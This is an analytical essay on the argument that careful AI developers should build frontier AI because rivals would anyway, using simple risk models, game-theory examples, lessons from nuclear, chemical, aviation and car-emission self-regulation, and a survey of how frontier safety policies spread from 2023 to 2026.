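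Now suppose that each system is a separate danger. The probability that both developers avoid a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the risk with both is 24%, against 20% with the rival alone. The careful developer has increased the total risk by adding a second system that can fail. Its presence helps only if it lowers the rival's risk, *r*, enough that 0.95 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 0.80, which means below about 15.8%. In this case the replaceability argument works only if there is a race to the top strong enough to cut the rival's risk by about a fifth.

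The table adds two variations. In each, all the developers are equally likely to finish first, and the careful developer's own risk stays at 5%.

| Rivals | Only the first system matters: risk without and with the careful developer | Every system is a danger: risk without and with the careful developer | Every system is a danger: each rival's risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 20% | 20%, 12.5% | 20%, 24% | 15.8% |
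| Four, at 20% each | 20%, 17% | 59%, 61% | 19.0% |
| One, at 8% | 8%, 6.5% | 8%, 12.6% | 3.2% |

With four rivals, the careful developer is less likely to finish first, so it achieves less by trying to win. But it also needs much less influence over each rival to justify its presence. Lowering the risk from all four from 20% each to just under 19% is enough. The argument is weakest when a rival is already fairly careful. To justify competing with a rival whose risk is 8%, the careful developer would have to bring that rival's risk below its own.

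Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was discussing a "hard takeoff", in which a system rapidly becomes far more capable than anything else. A lead of a few weeks could then be decisive. Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast supports the first premise but makes a decisive lead seem less likely. If rivals' systems arrive soon afterwards and are about as powerful, finishing first is much less important, and every developer's safety matters. The more easily others could replace a careful developer, the more its case for building AI depends on its influence over them.

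Anthropic did not explain that influence in *Core Views*. Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive partly for this reason. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, he asked how the company's actions would affect other laboratories and why they would pay attention to its safety work. He also thought Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would have enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the company needed to explain why they would resist. If they didn't resist, the 5% in the example would rise too.

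### Whether the belief makes itself true

If every developer builds because it expects the others to, the premise that someone else will build it anyway is true, but only because they all believe it. Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each can truthfully claim that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Two developers who would each have built a dangerous system even if the other had not are in much the same position.

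Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) gives an example of contributions to harm that are too small to notice. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later they change their method, and each bandit takes one bean from every villager. No bandit now does perceptible harm to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. A company whose latest launch speeds up the industry by an amount nobody can measure could likewise claim that it does no perceptible harm.

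Anthropic's defenders can accept both examples because they claim that Anthropic reduces the harm, not merely that it makes no difference. In their view, Anthropic is like someone who joins the bandits to persuade them to take fewer beans. Parfit and Glover's reasoning doesn't show that this person is wrong to join, but it does mean that "they would have done it anyway" is not enough to justify joining, and that we should ask whether the bandits now take fewer beans.

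Grace (2022) used a simple game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* to show how much depends on what each side expects. Two players start with ten units each, and building AI costs one. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes the other's ten units. The average results for one player are as follows.

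| | The rival builds | The rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold off | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the best move is to do whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% it is best to build regardless of what the rival does, and above 90% it is best not to. Grace's payoffs are made up, and they treat extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower cutoff would fall to about 8%. So over a wide range of risks, "they will build it anyway" is a good reason to build if it is true, but if it could have been false, it is disastrous for both sides to believe it, because both will then build.

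Amodei would reply that the premise doesn't depend on what a few companies believe. He points to the technology's economic and military value and the lack of a way to enforce an agreement, and he doesn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop. Grace answers that societies have often held back valuable technologies. Several countries have separately declined to pursue human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, although these might have made them more competitive. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Even without deliberate restraint, valuable technologies can go undeveloped for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

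None of these closely matches AI in 2026, when companies already have the money, staff and computers, but they are evidence against the idea that a profitable technology always arrives on schedule. Amodei also assumes in his own proposals that people can change the schedule. He wants to deny authoritarian states advanced chips so that democracies gain a few years' lead. Democracies could then use some of that time to build AI more carefully, under a common legal framework for their companies. If that could work, the speed of AI development is partly a policy choice.

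His claim about single companies is easier to defend. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. The two companies might still be able to slow down together, and if each would prefer to, the obstacle is that neither can be sure the other would do the same. Askell and Carlsmith concede something similar when they write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

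Anthropic says in its policy that it won't pause alone, which gives its rivals one more reason to expect the race to continue. But it also promises to meet stricter standards if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Matching the rival is the right strategy in Grace's game, but it leads to restraint only if the players start from restraint or one of them shows restraint first.

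### Whether safety-minded developers sped up the race

Entering a race can also speed it up. OpenAI's emails show competition intensifying from its first day, even though it was a nonprofit with no product to sell. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February, Musk wanted OpenAI to "redouble our efforts" and achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that leading researchers would take it seriously.

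The more serious charge concerns GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Anthropic writes in *Core Views* that the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that DeepMind moved more resources into language models after seeing GPT-3. She writes that Google's leaders resisted pooling their computing power for one giant model until OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022, and that Chinese companies and investors began seriously funding such models only after that. Hao concluded that it took OpenAI's particular combination of rich backers, ideology and fundraising talent to build such models when it did.

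If Hao is right, "someone else will build it anyway" was a poor description of 2019. Google's researchers had invented the underlying design, so somebody would probably have built large language models eventually, but perhaps some years later. The first premise, as people usually state it, only requires that someone would build them eventually. The conclusion doesn't follow from that, because safety researchers could have used the extra years.

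The value of a delay depends on what developers would do with the extra time. Suppose each additional year of safety research cuts every developer's chance of catastrophe by a tenth. If only the first system matters, a lone rival at 20% would need about four and a half years to get down to 12.5%, so a careful developer that brought the finish forward by less than that would still have reduced the risk. Against a rival at 8%, bringing it forward by about two years would cancel the benefit. If every system is a separate danger, the careful developer's entry already adds to the risk, and any speeding up adds more.

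Anthropic can point to some restraint after its founders left OpenAI. It wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also held Claude back in 2022, but the AI boom began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. This is reasonable evidence that one company's restraint may delay progress by only months. However, the example is awkward for the argument that someone else will build it anyway, because OpenAI was itself founded on the idea that a safer developer should build advanced AI before Google.

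Starting with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, Anthropic released models that it described as ahead of its competitors' on most common tests. Critics see this as the acceleration that *Core Views* had warned about. Defenders answer that a company with second-rate models would attract neither the money nor the attention it needs to influence anyone. Both may be right, and the two effects are hard to compare. The charge of acceleration seems stronger to me for the years up to 2022, when few others were investing heavily, than for Anthropic's presence now.

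It is also a weaker argument for leaving, because a company that quit today could not undo the investment its founders helped prompt.

### Everyone is the careful one

The second premise requires a developer to judge its own carefulness, and nearly every developer judges in its own favour. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and, for that reason, racing each other to build a superintelligent AI that shared human interests. They had founded OpenAI together in 2015 to get ahead of Google.

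In January 2016 Musk received an email warning that OpenAI's plan to give its research away was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. The *OpenAI Email Archives* version blacks out the sender's name, but the copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. Sutskever partly conceded the point to his colleagues. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

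Suppose two developers each estimate their own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%, when both risks are actually 20%. Each concludes that its joining lowers the overall risk from 20% to 12.5%. If only the first system matters, the true risk is 20% whether one or both take part. If every system is a danger, the second developer's joining raises the true risk from 20% to 36%.

Some developers are more careful than others, even though all of them claim to be. Outside comparisons such as the AI Safety Index, which gave Anthropic the best grades in 2025, are better evidence of this than a company's opinion of itself. But being more careful justifies a developer's place in the race only while it remains true, so a developer that relaxes its standards to stay ahead weakens its own justification. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a commitment not to go ahead if doing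 so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned in 2026.

### Whether a careful developer has to be in front

Even a developer that is right to think itself careful might do more good by staying behind its rivals. Grace built a second model in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. The rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who does the same has a 50% chance of finishing first, and one who works only on safety has no chance. Grace assumes that if an AI's makers fail to control its goals, it has a 7% chance of destroying humanity and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. She also assumes that the rival would use winning somewhat less well.

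In Grace's model of this situation, the more responsible player should work entirely on safety and let the rival win, even though racing looks like the better choice, because the player's research gets the rival halfway to full safety. If that halves the 7% chance of extinction, the risk is 3.5% when the rival wins, compared with 7% in an all-out race, whoever wins. Grace says the model is flawed and that its results change with the assumptions, so it is better evidence against confident intuitions than for any particular strategy.

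The most important assumption is that half of the safety work carries over to the other side. Grace imagines a friend objecting that the other side might not use the research. If none of it carried over, the careful player would just be letting a developer with no safeguards win, the outcome Anthropic's policy warns about. If most of it did, a careful developer could accept falling somewhat behind, provided it could still do useful research from that position.

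## How one developer's safety practice can raise its rivals'

Much of the good a careful developer can do, whether it leads the race or follows, depends on other companies changing their practices. They might copy a safeguard because it proved cheap, or because customers, employees or governments have begun to expect it. But this happens only if someone gains enough from the change, and often no one does. AI developers have had only a few years to influence one another this way, while companies in other industries have had decades.

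### Making a safeguard easier to copy

A company considering a new safeguard often doesn't know how much speed, money or goodwill it would lose by adopting it. The first developer to adopt one takes the commercial risk and gets a reputation for responsibility in return, and other companies can learn from its results. If it launches a model with a filter on weapons questions and its sales hold up, safety staff at other companies can cite it as a precedent, and their executives can no longer say that a filter would ruin the business.

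A precedent helps only if doubt about the cost was what held the other companies back, which was not the case in offshore oil. After the Piper Alpha rig exploded in the late 1980s, Britain began to require operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which reported in 2011, found that many companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico already worked this way in the North Sea and Canada. Shell also did so in American waters, although no rule required it, and promoted the approach to the rest of the industry. But the industry's main American trade association campaigned for years against making such systems compulsory. The US government did not require them until September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and almost two decades after Britain.

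A leader can also publish its methods, which saves its rivals the research. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units, a published method lowers *k* for everybody. The publisher gives up an advantage but may benefit if the industry shares one reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the American chemical industry, suggests that a company like DuPont has so much at stake in how the public sees chemicals that it may gain by passing proprietary know-how to its dirtier competitors. AI developers have a similar reason to share safety research, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that they coordinate this research to avoid a race to the bottom. Developers have much less reason to share a method that would also improve a rival's product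 or reveal how their own works.

A developer that gets a safety method for free still has to pay to run the safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $10 billion a year on the computing power that answers users' questions, and a filter adds 5% to that cost, or $500 million every year it runs. Ten people paid $500,000 each could write a frontier safety policy in a year for $5 million, a hundredth as much.

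Publishing a policy also doesn't put a company behind its rivals, whereas delaying a launch can. A month's delay does fairly little harm if everyone waits, but a lot if a competitor spends the month signing up customers. Because outsiders can read a policy more easily than they can judge a filter, a company that copies only the policy may get much of the credit. King and Lenox call this symbolic adoption. They also describe a "smoke screen" effect, in which the public finds it harder to pick out the bad companies once every company has signed the same standard.

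### Customers, employees and ratings

Customers reward the kinds of safety they notice. They complain or leave if a model invents facts or does things they didn't ask for, so its developer has to fix the problem quickly. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, gives an example from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both had models with trustworthiness problems. He expected that once one company found a fix, the other would quickly have to find one too.

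This kind of pressure can greatly improve safety when the customers are also the likely victims. In the 1950s, according to the oil spill commission, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. Boeing had to change that for its commercial business to grow. Between 1955 and 1991 the number of flights rose ten- to twentyfold, while major accidents fell to four or five a year, so flying became roughly 30 to 60 times safer per flight. Regulation contributed too. Boeing worked closely with the Federal Aviation Administration, which relies on engineers inside the manufacturers to check and approve technical data on its behalf.

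Aviation also had many accidents to learn from. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025), by an air-safety researcher, reports more than 89,000 worldwide since the first death in 1908 and likens today's AI industry to aviation's early, more dangerous years. AI developers can learn from small failures in much the same way, but a safeguard against a man-made pandemic has to work before one occurs.

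Most victims of such a pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it, and even those who were would have little reason to pay for prevention. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, and the $500 million filter lowers its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The filter then prevents an average of $1 billion of harm a year, twice what it costs, but that protection is worth only about 12 cents to each of the world's eight billion people. If the developer has 100 million paying customers and charges each of them what the filter is worth to them, it collects about $12 million, or 2.5% of the cost. A customer wouldn't rationally pay even the 12 cents, because the filter protects people whether or not they pay.

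Experts see the same mismatch in AI generally. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

Some customers do care about more than their own safety. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. But the Defense Department had cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Customers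 rewarded Anthropic's public stand with a burst of downloads, but the dispute had made headlines, and most safeguards will never get that kind of coverage.

Employees may know more than customers about how carefully a company works, and the best researchers are scarce enough to bargain. A developer with a good safety record can hire people who would turn down its rivals, so the rivals have a reason to improve their own safety practices. The rivals can also offer more money, which AI companies have been doing on a large scale.

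The least careful company could even become less careful, because if everyone who worries about safety leaves for a more careful employer, nobody is left to argue with those who stay. Some of Anthropic's critics make a related complaint, that its reputation attracts engineers who would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, Anthropic's reputation speeds up the race by bringing in people who help make its models more capable.

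Public ratings such as the AI Safety Index could in principle help everyone choose, but raters depend heavily on what companies disclose. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) found that many AI laboratories disclose so little about their safety measures and testing that outsiders struggle to verify their claims. If raters can't tell a good safeguard from a poor one, a developer gains little by paying for the good one. A low grade also has to have consequences for the company, and a company whose customers never read the ratings can ignore it.

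### When lawmakers adopt the leader's standard

A law can bind companies that customers and employees don't influence. The political scientist David Vogel described one way this happens, which he called the California effect. California set strict limits on car exhaust, and because it was a large market, carmakers developed the technology to keep selling there. Once they had it, they wanted other governments to require it too, so that competitors couldn't undercut them in their home markets with dirtier, cheaper cars.

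Some scholars call the race among states to loosen corporate law the Delaware effect. Standards fall in this case because a company can incorporate in Delaware and still do business everywhere. A carmaker that moves its factory to a lax state, by contrast, still has to meet California's standards to sell its cars there. Standards tend to rise when a product must meet the rules of the place where it is sold, and to fall when companies can choose whose rules they follow.

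Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, tested Vogel's idea internationally. In 1970 the United States called for a 90% cut in exhaust emissions from new cars. Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, wanted Europe to adopt the American standards. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed them, and Europe adopted milder ones. By 1976 only the United States and Japan had comprehensive standards. That number rose to 46 countries by 2000 and 67 by 2009, more than half of them developing countries, and no country had repealed its standards.

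To find out why, Saikawa examined 129 countries between 1980 and 2000 and modeled each one's chance of adopting standards in a given year. She estimated that the odds were about six times as high for a country that sent all its car exports to markets with standards as for one that sent none. Carbon dioxide from transport, which she used as a stand-in for local air pollution, made no detectable difference. China fits the pattern, since carmakers that already had the technology lobbied for the European standards, and the government adopted them in 2000 over strong opposition from other domestic firms.

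*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* also found evidence consistent with trade raising car standards in developing countries. The effect seems to be weaker outside products like cars. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what industries in American states spent on controlling pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". Factory pollution stays where the goods are made, even when they are sold in California, so other states have no similar reason to match California's rules.

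In AI, a California effect depends largely on whether a developer would find it cheaper to make one version of a model or several. Carmakers generally didn't want to maintain separate production lines. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, regardless of where it plans to sell the model, so when a large market requires these tests, customers elsewhere benefit too. Filters are easier to switch off in individual countries, so a California effect is more likely for testing than for filters, unless customers elsewhere also want the filters.

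A law that requires safety practices helps a developer that already follows them, because its rivals must take on the same expense. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard that would make the leading companies' existing practices mandatory, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He argued that companies might have less incentive to stay transparent as their models became more complex, and that society doesn't rely on hope in other vital matters.

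Opponents can attack the same self-interest. Political scientists call an alliance of idealists and profiteers "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported bans on alcohol. A company that lobbies for rules it already meets can be accused of being both. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't help a lawmaker judge whether a particular rule protects the public or the company that proposed it.

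### The fear of someone else's accident

Companies may also improve one another's safety because they expect to be punished together. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another such accident could hurt every utility with a nuclear plant, however well it ran its own. That December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police its members. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, Rees judged it a surprising success.

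INPO relies on inspection. The oil spill commission described how the system worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 66 sites. Every two years a team of about 20 people, including some on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them all the grades. Any chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged the better plants less.

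Even here, peer pressure needed the backing of a regulator with the power to close a plant. In December 1984 INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. Three years later INPO was still describing "serious performance problems" there and at the owner's headquarters. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had ordered the plant to shut. INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The industry took INPO much more seriously afterwards.

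Over the following decades American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the rate of what the commission calls "collective radiation accidents" fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. The federal regulator was also active throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

After a similar scare, the chemical industry set up a weaker form of self-regulation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations impose such codes only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't control itself. In 1989 the Chemical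 Manufacturers Association made its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution standard that companies had to meet. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so over the code when King and Lenox studied it.

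King and Lenox had unusually good data, because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production. This let them test whether members of Responsible Care were cleaning up faster than similar companies outside it.

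Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and in one set of regressions members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test compared each company before and after it joined or left and found no significant difference, but few companies joined or left during the period, so the test had little power to detect one. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about whether membership did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

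The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look worse than they were.

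The oil spill commission judged Responsible Care more favorably, citing an analysis that credited peer pressure from the executives of leading firms. That pressure may well have been real, but King and Lenox measured factory emissions, and their evidence is more convincing for the 1990s. They also explain why a shared fear might not make an industry much safer. Fishermen who overfish lose the fish, but chemical companies feared for their reputation, which an industry can protect by changing what people think. It can also lobby, as the oil industry did.

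### What the successful programmes had in common

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists the problems that any such club has to overcome. Bad companies join to hide among good ones, members do less than they promised once they are in, and outsiders enjoy the better reputation without contributing. Honest inspection helps with the first two. Dealing with companies that refuse to join takes some power over them, which INPO had because the insurer required plant owners to be active members or to arrange equivalent oversight. No owner had ever left INPO.

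| | Who checked | What a laggard risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust standards | Governments of importing countries | Losing the export market | Spread from 2 countries in 1976 to 67 in 2009 |
| Civil aviation | Federal regulator, helped by engineers inside the manufacturers | Refusal of approval, loss of passengers | About a third as many accidents a year, with at least ten times as many flights |
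| Nuclear power after 1979 | INPO, with the federal regulator inspecting separately | Embarrassment, higher premiums, shutdown | Sharp fall in emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Each company checked itself | Gentle pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Risk at investment banks, 2004–2008 | The banks assessed themselves | Little, since the scheme was voluntary | The regulator ended it as "fundamentally flawed" |

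In the three successes, someone outside the company checked its work, and a government could stop it from doing business if it failed. Andrew King similarly argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on the threat of regulation or the power of campaign groups, judge compliance clearly and impartially, and often use third parties to check it. The chemical industry moved in this direction, and by 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, as the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*.

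These cases nearly always combined inspection with regulation, so they can't show which mattered more. They do suggest that a club of AI developers with neither would achieve little. Competition law is one obstacle to a stronger club, since it often limits how far companies may go in punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they share a danger. But American utilities hardly competed with one another, so a plant manager could help fix another utility's problems without helping a rival. The utilities also used a few well-known reactor designs. The oil spill commission worried that an INPO for drilling would fail because companies wouldn't let competitors' staff see their technology, and AI developers guard their secrets at least as closely. An AI version of INPO would probably need independent inspectors, and it would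 still have no power over a developer in a country that didn't take part.

### The adoption problem

Adler's "adoption problem", getting every relevant developer to be safe enough, is hard partly because customers, employees and raters mostly judge developers against one another. Once a developer is about as careful as its rivals, it has little more to gain from these groups by becoming safer. All of the developers could therefore stop at a level of safety that is better than before but still too low.

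The pressure is also weakest on the developers that most need it. A developer whose customers want an unfiltered model would lose business by adding a filter. If its staff don't object to leaving the filter out, and it has no safety reputation to protect, it has little reason to add one. And if it publishes its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without any filter it does add.

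Even strong pressure may not persuade every developer. Suppose seven developers can each build a model that would help someone make a pathogen, and each has a 90% chance of adopting good safeguards in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all seven do so is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. To raise that to 90%, each developer would need to be about 98.5% likely to adopt them. In reality, developers influence one another's decisions, which should make it somewhat more likely that all seven comply, though the last holdout is likely to be the one that cares least what the others do.

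The best reply is that a law can make the last company adopt a safety practice if competition doesn't. The leaders develop the practice, show that they can sustain it, and give lawmakers something definite to require. Adler, who wants a legal minimum, acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never said a race to the top is enough.

The history of car exhaust limits partly supports this reply. Congress set limits in 1970, before anyone had the technology to meet them, and had to postpone them from the mid-1970s to 1983. Most other countries waited until the mid-1980s, when carmakers could readily fit the equipment. The American law pushed companies to invent that equipment, so lawmakers don't always have to wait for one company to lead, but they could move much faster once the equipment existed. An AI developer that has already built and run a safeguard can spare lawmakers a similar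 delay.

How much the reply achieves depends on which practices become law. Amodei's transparency standard would require every large developer to disclose its safety testing, and disclosure is already the easiest practice for companies to copy. The standard would make careless developers easier to identify, but it would not require them to run a good filter or delay a launch.

Voluntary practice can also take the place of a law. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. Similarly, American power companies opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal, and offered a voluntary "Action Plan". The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released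 more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

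## How safety policies spread from 2023 to 2026, and why

Frontier safety policies are a good test of whether AI developers copy one another, because they are public and most are dated. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed within 18 months. Almost no others did after that until DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026.

| Developer | First published policy | Months after Anthropic |
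|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Magic, Naver | Between May 2024 and February 2025 | 8–17 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 17 |
| G42, Cohere | Early February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 17 |
| Amazon, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | February or March 2025 | 17–18 |
| DeepSeek | 3 December 2026 | 39 |
| Alibaba, Mistral, Zhipu AI | None by June 2026 | At least 33 |

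The exact dates for Meta and Microsoft come from a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The table gives a range for several others. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* appears to list companies in order of publication, which puts G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the Canadian developer Cohere between Meta and Microsoft. METR (2025) had counted all twelve by March of that year. Nvidia was probably the last, since an earlier version of METR's list included it among the companies without a policy. The finished version of xAI's policy is dated 20 August 2025, 23 months after Anthropic's.

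### The promises made in Seoul

Many of these dates fall close to a deadline that the companies had accepted. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

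*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) quotes the main promises. The signatories would assess the risks of their models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. But as Tech Monitor pointed out, they had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds, so each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable.

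The Seoul commitments were more demanding than the ones companies had made at the White House a year earlier. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists seven White House signatories in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and eight more that September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. Those companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect their weights and report publicly on what the models could do, but they did not promise to name a level of danger at which they would stop.

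METR noted in August 2024 that three of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven more had done so by March 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. The other six had not: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the four companies that joined later, Nvidia and the American coding start-up Magic published policies, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

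Eight of the twenty signatories have no policy, the figure Zhang and colleagues give in a paper that first circulated in November 2025. The eight include all three Chinese signatories. The count depends slightly on what qualifies as a policy. IBM has published a summary of how it governs AI, and Samsung has a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR accepts neither as a framework for severe risks. A missing policy matters less at Samsung or IBM, which don't compete to build the most capable models, than at Zhipu AI.

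Little had changed by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and the French developer Mistral still had no published framework. By then, Mistral had also signed the European Union's code of practice, so it had made two public commitments on safety frameworks without publishing one. Companies seem to have suffered very little for missing the Seoul deadline. DeepSeek, the most prominent company to publish a policy since then, had never signed the Seoul commitments.

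### A separate route in China

Chinese developers have made most of their safety promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to look harder at AI misuse in "frontier fields". One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute dismissed such commitments as "generic".

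That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to follow that was much closer to a Western policy. In it, a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk that can lead a developer to restrict a model's further development or release. Chinese developers therefore had a local template 17 months before DeepSeek published its policy.

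DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes how DeepSeek sorts new models into tiers by comparing them with other companies' models in each area. A model weaker than the best one with downloadable weights is in the lowest tier, L1, and DeepSeek can release it after the normal safety tests. L2 models match or beat the best downloadable model but fall short of the best closed ones, and they need a further risk analysis and stricter safeguards. L3 models are level with the frontier or beyond it, and DeepSeek will release their weights only if its tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

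An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights for any model in L2 or L3. Before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it also tests the model without the filters that protect its website, because downloaded copies don't include those filters.

Anthropic's threshold for weapons is an ability that a model either has or lacks, while DeepSeek's tiers also depend on what other companies have released. If another company releases a stronger downloadable model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 and face lighter checks, even though it is as dangerous as before. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can already download a better one. But it also means that a careless release by another company lowers the standard DeepSeek applies to itself.

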